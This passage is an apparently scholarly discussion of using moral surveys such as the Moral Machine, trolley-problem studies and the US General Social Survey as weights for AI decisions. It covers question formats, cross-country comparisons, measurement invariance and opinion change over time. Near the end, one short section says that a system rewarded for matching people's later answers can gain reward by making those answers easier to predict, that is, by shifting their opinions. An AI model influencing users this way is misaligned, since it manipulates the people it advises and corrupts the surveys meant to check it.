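Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had asked the model to choose between saving people in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues asked about every pairing of 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose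 "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

They conclude that the question format largely creates the preferences it appears to measure. But GPT-4o may instead have learned in training that equality is the acceptable answer to an open question about nationality, and the forced choice may reveal a leaning that doesn't show when it can choose a neutral option. Awad and colleagues suggested something similar about their visitors' tendency to spare high-status characters. Either way, anyone who wants to predict a model's decisions has to test it in the format in which it will make them. A model that answers "No preference" when that option is available may still show a preference when it has to pick one of two patients.

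Format effects can also get into training data, because developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters. They usually validate such a judge by checking how often it agrees with people, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that high agreement means little if the people had no real preferences. Random errors also limit agreement. If 15% of human answers are wrong, a judge that always gave each rater's true opinion would match only 85% of the answers. To do consistently better, a judge would have to predict the errors themselves, for example by favouring the first answer shown, as the human raters did.

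## Comparisons between countries and groups

Random errors and question formats can distort a weight even among respondents from one place. A developer who sells a system in many countries has a further problem, because one public's weights may not fit another. The Moral Machine's AMCE of 0.49 for age is a worldwide figure, but the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in some countries than in others.

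### How the Moral Machine grouped countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents each. The largest national sample had 448,125. For each country, they calculated nine AMCEs, one per factor, and standardised them by subtracting the average of all the countries and dividing by the typical spread between countries. The nine standardised scores serve as a country's coordinates, and the distance between two countries is calculated in the same way as Takemoto's distance for language models, except that Takemoto used raw AMCEs.

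The clustering algorithm starts with each country in its own group. At each step it merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups, until one group is left. The merges form a tree, which an analyst can cut near the top for a few large groups or lower down for many small ones. Awad and colleagues chose a cut that gives three groups.

| Cluster | Members include | Preferences compared with the other clusters |
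|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | In between on age and social status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Central and South America, France, some territories with French ties | Stronger for the young, women, the fit and people of high status, weaker for humans over pets |

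The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. Translation doesn't seem to have produced the clusters, because they also appeared among visitors who used only the pictures and never opened the written descriptions. Spain was also next to Portugal in the Western cluster, not with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

Standardising gives every factor the same influence on the grouping, even the very weak preference for letting the car stay on course. It also removes the zero point, so a country that clearly favours the young gets a negative score on age if most other countries favour them more. The clusters therefore differ in how strong their preferences are, but not necessarily in what they prefer.

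Ng and Kasneci (2026) reanalysed the public dataset in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* and found that all 130 countries favoured the larger group, the young and people of higher status. Awad and colleagues report that nearly all countries also favoured women.

The strength of a preference is much less certain in countries with few respondents. If 100 people complete one session each, they judge about 200 dilemmas designed to test age. With that sample, an AMCE near 0.49 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.12 from chance alone. The two highest AMCEs for age in the dataset are from Guernsey (0.64) and Réunion (0.60). Both are small territories, and small samples often produce extreme values.

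### Who visited the site

Awad and colleagues describe the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who might buy a driverless car early. The best figures on who used the site come from about 20,000 users who filled in a survey about themselves in a separate section with classic trolley problems. Three-quarters were men, three-quarters were younger than 32, and 73% had a college education. They also leaned left and were not very religious.

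A hypothetical example shows how an excess of young visitors can distort national figures. In two countries, people under 32 have an AMCE for age of 0.50 and older people have one of 0.30. A quarter of the adults in each country are under 32, so the true average in both is 0.35. If three-quarters of the visitors from one country are under 32, the site records 0.45 there. If half of the visitors from the other country are under 32, it records 0.40. Both figures are too high, and they differ by 0.05 even though the true averages are the same.

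Researchers can correct for this by post-stratification, which weights each age group by its share of the population instead of its share of the sample. In the example, that gives 0.35 for both countries. Awad and colleagues ran such an analysis and count it as a sign that their data are reliable. But the correction works only if the older people who visited the site answer like the older people who didn't, and it can't adjust for traits nobody recorded, such as an interest in online quizzes about moral dilemmas.

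The errors may be modest. Among the 492,921 Moral Machine visitors who gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religious views, none of these characteristics had an effect as large as 0.1 on any AMCE, and no two groups leaned in opposite directions. This is reassuring about the direction of the preferences, but less so about the gaps between countries, some of which may be no larger than 0.1.

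Awad and colleagues also report that the national results correlate with other facts about the countries. Visitors from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save more lives, and visitors from countries with more economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters less equally. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its Moral Machine results differed from the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. These patterns are very unlikely to be pure noise, but they could reflect differences in who visited the site, because internet access and interest in driverless cars probably also vary with wealth and culture.

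### The same order, different levels

Trolley problems allow a cleaner comparison, since everyone judges the same few cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had used the Moral Machine's trolley section. Each participant judged Switch, Footbridge and a third case called Loop, in random order. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the one person's body stops it.

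Averaged over countries, 81% of participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. In an earlier project, Loop was slightly more acceptable than Switch in two of 19 countries, but those two had a median of only 39 people per case, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Participants in China and Japan accepted sacrifice much less often than Americans did, but the United States ranks near the top of the Western countries, and China and Japan rank near the bottom of the Asian ones. Studies that compare only these three countries therefore probably exaggerate the difference between East and West.

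Awad and colleagues tested which variations were real by looking at how they changed with sample size. The gap between Switch and Loop differed a lot among countries with few participants but hardly at all among countries with many, as would happen if the differences were due to chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples, so people in different countries probably disagree about how much worse it is to push someone.

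One possible explanation is relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can leave old friends and find new ones. Where that is hard, approving of a sacrifice may be riskier, because others trust people less for it. In the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with acceptance of sacrifice at 0.56 to 0.67, depending on the case. A few Asian countries accounted for most of the relationship, so it needs testing elsewhere.

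All of these participants came from the same website, but the agreement between countries is unlikely to reflect the kind of person who visits it, because a differently recruited sample also showed agreement. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, Bago and colleagues found that people accepted sacrifice more in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries they studied. Their participants came from university pools and online panels, and about two-thirds were women, whereas the website's users were mostly men. Each person also judged only one version of the trolley problem, so nobody could adjust one verdict to fit another.

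Bago and colleagues also tested two reasons why the push seems worse. One is personal force, meaning that the killer uses muscle power on the victim, and the other is intention, the distinction in the doctrine of double effect between killing as a means and killing as a side effect. Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in each of the Moral Machine's three clusters. The team then tested whether the two factors together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, using a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They required a Bayes factor of at least 10. It was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern.

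These figures show only that the evidence outside the West was inconclusive, not that cultures differ. The Southern cluster had 690 participants instead of the planned 1,800. The researchers had also excluded 81% of all participants, for reasons such as failing an attention check or already knowing the trolley problem. When they included everyone, the trolley cases gave strong evidence for the combined effect in the Eastern cluster too, but a second set of dilemmas, about speedboats, did not.

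Awad and colleagues attribute the universal order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* criticises this explanation for lack of supporting evidence. Cultures might, for instance, share a norm against violence, which would produce the same order. Both samples also consisted mainly of young, educated people with internet access. *Beyond Trolleyology* mentions a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua favoured the greater good less than Canadians did, which suggests that support for the greater good varies even more outside such samples.

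Agreement on direction is enough for a designer who wants to know whether most people in every country would rather save more lives. But when two preferences conflict, the decision depends on their relative strength. Suppose a car must hit either three elderly people or two children. In one country, the extra life is worth 0.5 points and youth is worth 0.4, so the car should spare the three elderly people. In another, the extra life is worth 0.3 and youth is still worth 0.4, so the car should spare the children, even though people in both countries favour saving more lives and favour saving the young.

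### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

A gap between two countries' averages shows a difference in moral views only if people with the same views would answer the question the same way in both countries. Researchers call this condition measurement invariance and can test it when a questionnaire has several statements about the same attitude. Here is a hypothetical questionnaire on respect for authority, with answers from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

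| Statement | Average in country X | Average in country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Children should obey their parents | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Employees should follow orders they dislike | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Citizens should respect their government | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Whole questionnaire | 4.0 | 4.7 |

People in Y score higher on respect for authority on average, but the two countries differ only on the third statement. Perhaps the translator chose a word for "respect" that means little more than being polite. The questionnaire fails the test, and a researcher who drops the third statement finds that the two countries have the same average.

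A formal test treats each answer as a starting level plus a slope times the person's underlying attitude:

answer = starting level + slope × attitude + random error

Researchers fit this model to both countries and check whether the fit gets much worse when the slopes, and then the starting levels, have to be equal. If the slopes are equal but the starting levels differ, as in the example, researchers can still compare how strongly the attitude is related to something else, such as age, within each country, but they can't compare the countries' averages. If the slopes differ as well, the same change in attitude moves the answers by different amounts, so comparing those relationships is also unreliable.

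The questionnaire would pass if people in Y scored one point higher on all three statements. A real difference in attitude would produce this pattern, but so would a general habit of ticking higher numbers. Passing the test therefore rules out problems with particular statements, but not a bias that affects all of them in the same way.

The Moral Machine has no set of statements to test in this way, and the check with pictures covers only translation. The same picture of a red light can mean different things in different countries. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and Awad and colleagues suggest this is presumably because they are used to people breaking rules. These visitors may care less about the law, or they may care just as much but see crossing on red as a trivial offence because everybody does it. Either would lower the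 AMCE for legality, and a car designer would want to know which was true.

Differences in random error cause a similar problem, because errors shrink AMCEs. Two countries with the same true AMCE of 0.50 would have measured AMCEs of 0.45 and 0.375 if their error rates were 5% and 12.5%. Bago and colleagues found that more participants in the Eastern and Southern clusters called the dilemmas confusing. Error probably can't explain the whole pattern in the Moral Machine, because it should weaken all of a country's preferences in the same proportion, and the Eastern cluster's preference for people crossing legally was as strong as elsewhere. But possible differences in error are another reason to trust the direction of a national preference more than its strength.

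### Country scores in a robot audit

Ng and Kasneci used country differences as a benchmark for language models that might control robots in homes, schools and public places. They asked four models, all since superseded, whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, a child and a grandparent are both in distress. In another, the robot can give therapy to either three people with dementia or one. In a third, a chief executive and a homeless patient both need a rehabilitation session. The models answered in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, as if working in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. Ng and Kasneci ran several versions of each prompt 100 times each, which produced 57,600 decisions.

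The human benchmark came from the Moral Machine's results website, which rescales each country's AMCE against those of 116 others:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

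Japan's 0.00 for the number of lives means only that Japan ranked last. Ng and Kasneci explain that Japan's AMCE before rescaling was 0.374, which corresponds to sparing the larger group about 69% of the time. If a developer used the 0.00 as a weight, a robot built for Japan would ignore the number of lives. It would be equally likely to help three people or one, and any other feature with a weight above zero could decide the choice.

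Under Ng and Kasneci's formula, a score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the weakest and the strongest preference among countries, although they describe it as the median country. If a few countries have unusually high AMCEs, most of the others will score below 0.50.

A country's score also depends on which other countries are in the comparison. The website appears to have left out Guernsey and Réunion, the two territories with the highest AMCEs for age. Including them would lower Mexico's score for favouring the young from 0.68 to about 0.56, even though Mexicans' answers would be the same. Scores can't be compared between rows of the table either, because each row has its own lowest and highest country. The American scores of 0.68 for numbers and 0.63 for age therefore don't show that Americans care more about numbers. Rescaling removes the information a moral weight is supposed to provide,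 which is how much one feature counts against another.

Ng and Kasneci avoid most of these problems by using only the order of the countries. They counted a pair of countries as a match if the model favoured, say, the young more often in the country with the higher score, and as a mismatch if it did the opposite. Then

τ = (matches − mismatches) / all pairs

where 1 means that the model always follows the human order and −1 that it always reverses it. Over 864 pairs, τ was 0.086. The researchers conclude that the models largely fail to distinguish between cultures in the way the human data do.

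That description is fair, but a low τ does not by itself show that a model makes bad decisions. Ties count towards the total number of pairs, so a model that helped the larger group every time in all four countries would get a τ of zero on that question, even though all four publics favour the larger group. Nearly half (48%) of the results on numbers were identical across countries. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that the four publics lean the same way and differ only in degree, and they present the audit as a description, not a rule that robots should follow local majorities.

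Some of the differences the models had to reproduce are also tiny. The figures in the paper's appendix imply that the age scale, from 0.00 to 1.00, spans only about 0.27 in AMCE, so Mexico's lead over the United States on that scale is worth about 0.013. Differences in the visitors' ages could easily produce a gap that small, but a model that reversed the two countries' order was still marked as a mismatch.

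Another weakness of the benchmark is its assumption that countries keep the same order when the question changes from whom a car should kill to whom a robot should help first, which Ng and Kasneci admit they can't test. The benchmark also always lists the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status first. To check whether the models tended to pick the first option, the researchers subtracted the same small amount from every result. Subtracting a constant can hardly change the order of countries, so the check would miss a tendency that was stronger in one language than in another.

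### Knobe against Stich and Machery

Philosophers have argued over similar evidence because many of their theories rest on intuitions, the immediate judgments people make about imagined cases. If those judgments depend on where someone grew up, they seem a poor guide to the truth. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher and psychologist at Yale, thinks they depend on it far less than anyone expected. In a 2019 paper, he cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants, including comparisons between cultures, research on children and replications of earlier experiments. Effects found in one group repeatedly appeared in others. He suggested that the capacities behind these intuitions might be partly innate.

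Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that each report a difference between groups, and Knobe's references include only four of the papers that reported them. Ten of the studies concern Knobe's best-known discovery, the "Knobe effect", which is that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. Two others found that philosophers judge what counts as knowledge very differently from both laypeople and other academics.

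Stich and Machery count over 40 million participants, but 39.61 million of those are decisions made by about 2.3 million people in the Moral Machine experiment. They concede that the total is misleading, and note that 97 of the studies, excluding the three largest, together still have more than 93,000 participants. They also define "demographic" broadly, to include personality, thinking style, philosophical training and sensitivity to disgust as well as culture, age and gender. That is reasonable if the question is whether intuitions can be trusted, since a judgment that depends on the judge's personality is also suspect, but it makes their results less informative about differences between countries.

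The two sides also look for different things in the same data. Stich and Machery count any statistically significant difference in the answers, while Knobe looks for a pattern that recurs from group to group. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replies that even the studies on the list show surprising robustness, despite their statistically significant differences.

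Suppose 90% of people in one country accept the sacrifice in Switch and 60% accept it in Footbridge, while in another country the figures are 70% and 40%. Knobe would correctly point out that the gap between the cases is 30 points in both countries, and Stich and Machery would be equally correct that the countries differ by 20 points on each case. A system that only has to rank the two acts would get the same ranking from either country, but a system that follows the majority would get different answers about Footbridge, because most people accept pushing the man in the first country but not in the second.

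Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, also claims that the tensions in people's intuitions are stable across situations as well as groups. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of moral luck. Many people think that a careless act deserves little blame if nobody gets hurt and a lot if somebody does, but also that luck alone can't make a difference to blame. These intuitions contradict each other, but each may be stable. Framing effects can still be large, since a question can bring one intuition or the other to mind. Someone who needs a single weight for how much outcomes count will therefore get an answer that depends on which intuition the question appeals to.

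Neither list of studies can show how common or how large group differences are. Knobe collected examples of agreement. Stich and Machery collected examples of difference, asked colleagues for more and stopped at 100. They leave out effect sizes because many of the original papers don't report them. In a large sample, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. A better test would choose studies at random, before anyone had looked at the results, and compare how much answers differ between groups with how much they differ between cases.

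## Surveys repeated over years and decades

Researchers in 2026 still grade language models against Moral Machine answers published in 2018. Whether those answers still describe the public depends on how fast moral opinion changes. On some questions it has hardly changed in fifty years, while on others a large majority has shrunk to a minority within a few decades.

Researchers follow opinion over time in two ways. In a repeated cross-section, they put the same question to a new sample each time, which shows how far the public as a whole has moved but not which people changed their minds. In a panel, they return to the same people, which can show who changed, but some people drop out, and answering once may affect later answers. The US General Social Survey (GSS), run since 1972 by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has mostly used new samples, but NORC also interviewed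 some respondents three times between 2006 and 2014.

### Same-sex relations and extramarital affairs

Since 1973, the General Social Survey has regularly asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. In 1973, 11% of the people who answered (159 of 1,448) chose "not wrong at all". The share was 13% in 1990 and 61% (1,377 of 2,249) in 2022. These percentages come from the raw counts in the survey's *homosex* table, without the usual adjustment for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample.

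Downey's *Sexual morality* extends the series to the 2024 wave and counts everyone who answers "always" or "almost always wrong" as opposed. Opposition fell by almost 50 percentage points in the 30 years after 1990 and has risen a little since 2020. Gallup asks whether same-sex relations are morally acceptable. According to its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), acceptance rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023 and 62% in May 2026.

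Nearly everyone in Downey's data calls extramarital sex wrong, in both the 1970s and the 2020s, but people have become more emphatic. NORC reports that an average of 70.5% said "always wrong" between 1973 and 1980, compared with 80.8% in 2012. An analyst who scored the answers from 1 to 4 and averaged them would find a change that disappears when the two strictest answers are combined.

Gallup's other questions show how much the pace of change varies. The figures for 2001 and 2025 come from Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*.

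| Behaviour | Morally acceptable in 2001 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% | 64% |
| Polygamy | 7% | 21% |
| Gambling | 63% | 63% |
| The death penalty | 63% | 56% |
| Medical testing on animals | almost two-thirds | just under half |
| Married people having an affair | 7% | 8% |
| Cloning humans | 7% | 8% |

Acceptance of gambling looks as steady as acceptance of affairs only because it fell back after climbing to 71% by 2020. The decline in support for animal testing is somewhat relevant to people who use the Moral Machine weights, because sparing humans over animals was one of the strongest preferences in that data. But the trend doesn't show that this weight has fallen, since someone can accept fewer experiments on animals and still always save the human in a car accident.

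The wording of a question also affects how much a long series changes. In 1985, 14% of GSS respondents said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all, while about a third of respondents to a Los Angeles Times survey had no problem with them. When NORC repeated the Los Angeles Times survey in 2024, the share had grown to about two-thirds (*Acceptance for Gay and Lesbian People Grows in the U.S*, 2024). That is a rise of about 33 points, compared with nearly 50 in the GSS.

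Changes in how people take a survey are harder to spot. NORC conducted the 2021 GSS mainly on the web because of the pandemic, after decades of mostly face-to-face interviews. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 57% in 2018 to 62% in 2021, and some of that rise may be due to the switch. The number of people who said they didn't know fell from 56 to 9, despite a larger sample, and another 46 skipped the question in 2021. The 2022 and 2024 waves mixed the two methods, and NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) mentions experiments on whether showing people options such as "no opinion" changes the results. Five points is small compared with a shift of fifty, but a developer who compares only two recent waves could easily mistake the effect of a new survey format for a change in morals.

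### Telling age, period and generation apart

Suppose 70-year-olds disapprove of something more often than 20-year-olds do. They may have become stricter with age, or they may have grown up in a stricter time and kept their views. Researchers call the second explanation a generation or cohort effect. Events or cultural changes can also shift the views of people of all ages at once, which is called a period effect.

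The difficulty in separating the three is arithmetical:

age = year of the survey − year of birth

A respondent's age is roughly the survey year minus their birth year, so any two of these numbers give the third. If opinion follows a straight line over time, the same data will therefore fit more than one mixture of ageing, period and generation effects, however large the sample. Analysts have to make an assumption to choose between them. Downey's model has a term for each birth year and each survey year but none for age, so any effect of ageing shows up in the other two. That is a defensible choice. Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* reports that older Americans hold more conservative views than younger ones, but that people on average become slightly more liberal as they get older.

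In the model, views on premarital sex changed mostly between generations. More than 70% of people born in 1900 called it wrong, compared with about 10% of those born in the 2000s, while the period effect spans only about 8 points. For same-sex relations, the generational and period effects are both substantial.

A rough calculation supports this. About half of American adults are under 48, so they were not yet adults 30 years earlier. If nobody ever changed their mind, disapproval could fall by 50 points in that time only if everybody who died had disapproved and nobody who came of age did. Many people who disapproved in 1990 must therefore have changed their minds.

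Generational replacement is also much too slow to explain the recent reversal. Gallup found that acceptance among Republicans fell 21 points between 2022 and 2026, to 35%, while acceptance among Democrats hardly changed. Because Gallup interviews new people each year, some of that drop could come from people joining or leaving the party rather than from Republicans changing their minds.

### Sacrificial dilemmas eight years apart

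Few long-running survey series cover the trade-offs that AI developers ask about. The closest evidence concerns dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. *The Consequentialist Scale* summarises studies from several cultures in which younger people favoured the greater good more often than older people did. *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman, 2018) combined three study designs to find out why.

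Hannikainen and colleagues found in a cross-sectional survey that older participants approved of sacrifice less. To test whether people become stricter with age, they had a panel judge several dilemmas again after eight years, and found no overall change. They then compared an earlier sample with a recent one of the same ages, and the recent sample approved of sacrifice more. They conclude that younger generations increasingly accept it.

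That is the simplest explanation, but the arithmetic above allows another. Suppose ageing makes people one point less approving each year, and cultural change makes everyone one point more approving. The two effects would cancel out in the panel. Older people would still be stricter in the cross-section, and a recent sample would still be more permissive than an earlier one of the same age. The generational explanation is more plausible because it needs only one cause, rather than two opposing causes of equal size, but a panel with no overall change cannot rule out the alternative.

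If the generational account is right, developers can expect the weight on saving more lives to rise slowly as younger generations replace older ones, even if no individual's views change. If the effects of ageing and cultural change are instead cancelling each other out, the trend could stop as soon as the culture stops changing.

### Do people change their minds?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting changes in the answers of General Social Survey (GSS) panel members, who were interviewed three times, about two years apart. They compared two accounts of what happens when someone gives a new answer. Under active updating, the new answer becomes the starting point for the next one. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed tendency, formed before the study began, and passing influences temporarily push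 answers away from it. Both accounts allow answers to vary a lot, but the changes last only under active updating.

To tell them apart, Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here α is a constant, and φ is the share of the prediction that rests on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If dispositions are settled, both earlier answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. The more people update, the closer φ comes to 1. The number β measures consistency. It is 0 if people answer at random and approaches 1 if their earlier answers predict the third almost perfectly.

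Of the 183 survey items tested, most had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 showed no evidence of updating. One example is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave different answers in the first two interviews. If all 257 had settled dispositions, the third answer would match the second about half the time, or in roughly 129 cases, compared with the 147 observed.

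Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra cases as the number of people who made a lasting change, less than 1% of the sample. This is probably too low, because the 129 also include some people who really changed their minds and would have kept their new answer in any case. If P people changed for good and the rest split evenly, then P + (257 − P) / 2 = 147, which makes P 37, or 1.6% of the sample. That is still small for two years, but if the changes all went one way, 1.6% every two years would add up to about 24% in 30 years.

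Vaisey and Kiley repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They treated each item in each of three panels as a separate case. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the 536 cases and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items favoured updating in all three panels, and they concern habits rather than moral opinions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

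The two researchers mention attitudes to gay rights among the exceptions, which fits the long series. Their 2020 method could also have missed some of the change. If everybody moved by the same amount between interviews, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would stay at 0.5. The finding that individuals are settled is therefore about their positions relative to one another, which can stay the same while the views of the whole population shift.

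The amount of updating depended on age for 22 items, and younger respondents updated more on most of them. On whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, there was no evidence of updating among people over 30. Some students recruited to supply weights for a medical system may therefore still be forming the views that the system will apply.

Converse's non-attitudes, the near-random answers of people with no opinion, don't last either, so they would also produce a φ of 0.5, but their β would be near zero, unlike that of settled opinions. Kiley and Vaisey find that people answer some items almost at random, as Converse would expect. But respondents were consistent on both prominent and obscure policy questions, which suggests more real opinions than his account allows. A middling β is ambiguous, because it could come from a whole population that wavers a little or from a mixture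 of firm believers and guessers.

### Spring and autumn morals

Some changes in survey answers are seasonal. *Do moral values change with the seasons?* (Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller, 2024) analysed 232,975 questionnaires that Americans filled in on a research website between 2011 and 2020. Respondents endorsed loyalty, respect for authority and purity more strongly in spring and autumn than in summer and winter. The cycle appeared in nine of the ten years. Endorsement of care and fairness followed no consistent seasonal pattern.

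Different people answered in different months, so the cycle might only reflect seasonal changes in who visits the site. In a further year of data, visitors' age, gender and income varied with the season. The cycle was weak and not statistically significant in that year's raw averages, but it became stronger when the researchers adjusted for those characteristics. This is evidence that changes in the recorded characteristics did not create the cycle, though changes in unrecorded ones still could have. Anxiety followed a similar cycle and explained part of the effect. Endorsement peaked twice a year in Canada and Australia, as it did in the United States, while in Britain it dipped only in summer.

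Season accounts for well under 1% of the differences between individual answers, but about 14% of the differences between weekly averages. Weights on the number of lives or on equal treatment probably have more to do with care and fairness than with purity, so they may not vary with the seasons. Either way, a developer can avoid the problem by repeating a survey in the same month, since a March survey followed by a June one could make respect for authority appear to be declining.

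### Which opinions will move next

If developers could predict which judgments will change, they would know which weights to check. Downey suggests that objections based on immediate, concrete harm may be stable, while those based on religion or social norms change more over time. An affair, for example, hurts somebody and breaks a promise, whereas many objections to same-sex relations appeal to religious teaching or traditional ideas of the family. Downey offers this only as a conjecture, because multiple-choice answers don't record people's reasons.

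In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Strimling and colleagues analysed 44 years of American polls. Positions tended to gain support if people could defend them with arguments about harm and fairness, and they gained it faster the better those arguments fitted. This would explain why acceptance of animal testing fell while acceptance of same-sex relations rose. If the same pattern holds for the Moral Machine, the preference for saving more lives should last and the preference for saving people of high status should weaken. But nobody has tested this prediction on the Moral Machine's weights, and even the best-known trend of this kind has reversed since 2022.

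### When the system changes the answers

All these series rely on the assumption that opinion moves independently of whoever is measuring it. An AI system that gives moral advice can break that assumption. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment in which people judged trolley problems after reading advice from ChatGPT. Their judgments moved towards whichever side the advice supported, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. The experiment measured an immediate effect, and the GSS panels suggest that most such effects would fade, but a person who uses an adviser every day is nudged in the same direction repeatedly.

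A hypothetical example shows how an AI system's recommendations could change the results of a later survey. At the start, 60% of people favour policy A and 40% favour B. The developer follows the majority, so the system always recommends A, and each year it persuades a tenth of those who still favour B to switch. After five years, B's support has fallen to 40 × 0.9⁵, or 24%. A new survey finds 76% in favour of A, and the developer concludes that the original weight was right and is now even more secure. If the system had recommended B from the start and been equally persuasive, support for A would have fallen to 35%, and the developer would have taken the new survey as confirmation that B was right.

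The effect can occur without any intention to manipulate, but training can make it worse. When a developer rewards a system for matching people's later answers, the system can get more reward by predicting those answers better or by making them easier to predict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues address this problem in *AI alignment with changing and influenceable reward functions* (2024), which Keswani and colleagues cite among the works that criticise the usual assumption that preferences are fixed.

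Kiley and Vaisey face a small version of the same difficulty, because taking part in a survey can lead people to form or change an opinion. They count such changes as genuine updating, whatever the source. That is reasonable for sociologists who want to know whether adults ever change, but the source is crucial for a developer, because the survey is supposed to check the system. The best safeguard is to introduce the system in some randomly chosen places before others and compare the answers. This has to be done before everyone uses the system, because after that no unaffected group remains.

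### Fixed weights, new surveys or a running average

Because opinion may move, a developer has to decide when to change the weights. The table compares four rules for doing so in a hypothetical case where each survey has 1,000 respondents and support for a policy rises by 1.6 points a year, about as fast as opposition to same-sex relations fell. The running average combines 30% of each new result with 70% of the previous estimate.

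| Rule | Surveys in ten years | Largest lag behind opinion | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first result | 1 | 16 points | ±3.1 |
| New survey every five years | 2 | 8 points | ±3.1 |
| New survey every year | 10 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 |
| Running average of yearly surveys | 10 | 5.3 points | ±1.3 |

The running average has less than half the random error of a single survey, but it lags when opinion is changing. Giving the latest result more weight shortens the lag but increases the random error. If opinion is as steady as it is on extramarital affairs, there is no lag, and nine of the ten yearly surveys are wasted money. Frequent surveys can also lead to changes in the weights based on chance variation. The margin of error on the difference between two surveys of this size is about 4.4 points, so even the fast trend in this example would take nearly three years to stand out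 from chance. A sensible schedule would therefore depend on the question, with the minimum shift needed to change the weights set in advance.

Modelling one person, such as a particular surgeon, calls for a different rule. Keswani and colleagues point to methods that give a person's latest choices more weight and to others that treat inconsistent choices as noise, and they warn that the right method depends on why the person's choices changed. In the GSS panels, φ is between 0.5 and 0.6 for most items, so a person's earlier answer is nearly as informative as the later one. This suggests that a developer should, by default, average the two almost equally unless there is evidence of a real change of mind. There is still reason to replace old national surveys, because even if nobody changes their mind, the population of 2036 will contain millions of adults whom nobody could have surveyed in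 2026. But GSS interviews are years apart and cover general attitudes, and no comparable panel exists for kidney patients or driverless cars.

The rules also differ in how exposed the weights are to the system's own influence on people's answers. Fixed weights are unaffected, because the developer collected them before anyone used the system. Weights from yearly surveys reflect that influence within a year, and a running average also reflects it, but more slowly. A developer who updates the weights should therefore keep the original answers and record how much of each later shift occurred among people who had never used the system.

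## Arguments for and against using survey distributions as moral parameters

Even a perfectly accurate survey of moral opinion would not show what a machine ought to do. If 75% of people in every country and decade, however the question was worded, wanted a driverless car to spare a child rather than a pensioner, it would not follow from this alone that the car ought to do so. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume. To cross it, the developer needs another premise, such as "a machine ought to do what most people think it should". A survey cannot establish that premise, because even if 90% of people agreed with it, a developer who adopted it for that reason would already be relying on it.

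The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers in machine ethics often treat what people think is right as what is right, without noticing. Philippa Foot devised the first trolley problem in 1967 for a discussion of abortion. Philosophers use such cases to find out which difference between two situations explains why people judge them differently, and the cases have no clear solution by design. They are therefore a poor standard for judging whether a machine chooses correctly. People who believe that there are no moral facts may reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this, but adds that a test against public opinion measures social acceptability, while researchers often present it as a measure of ethics.

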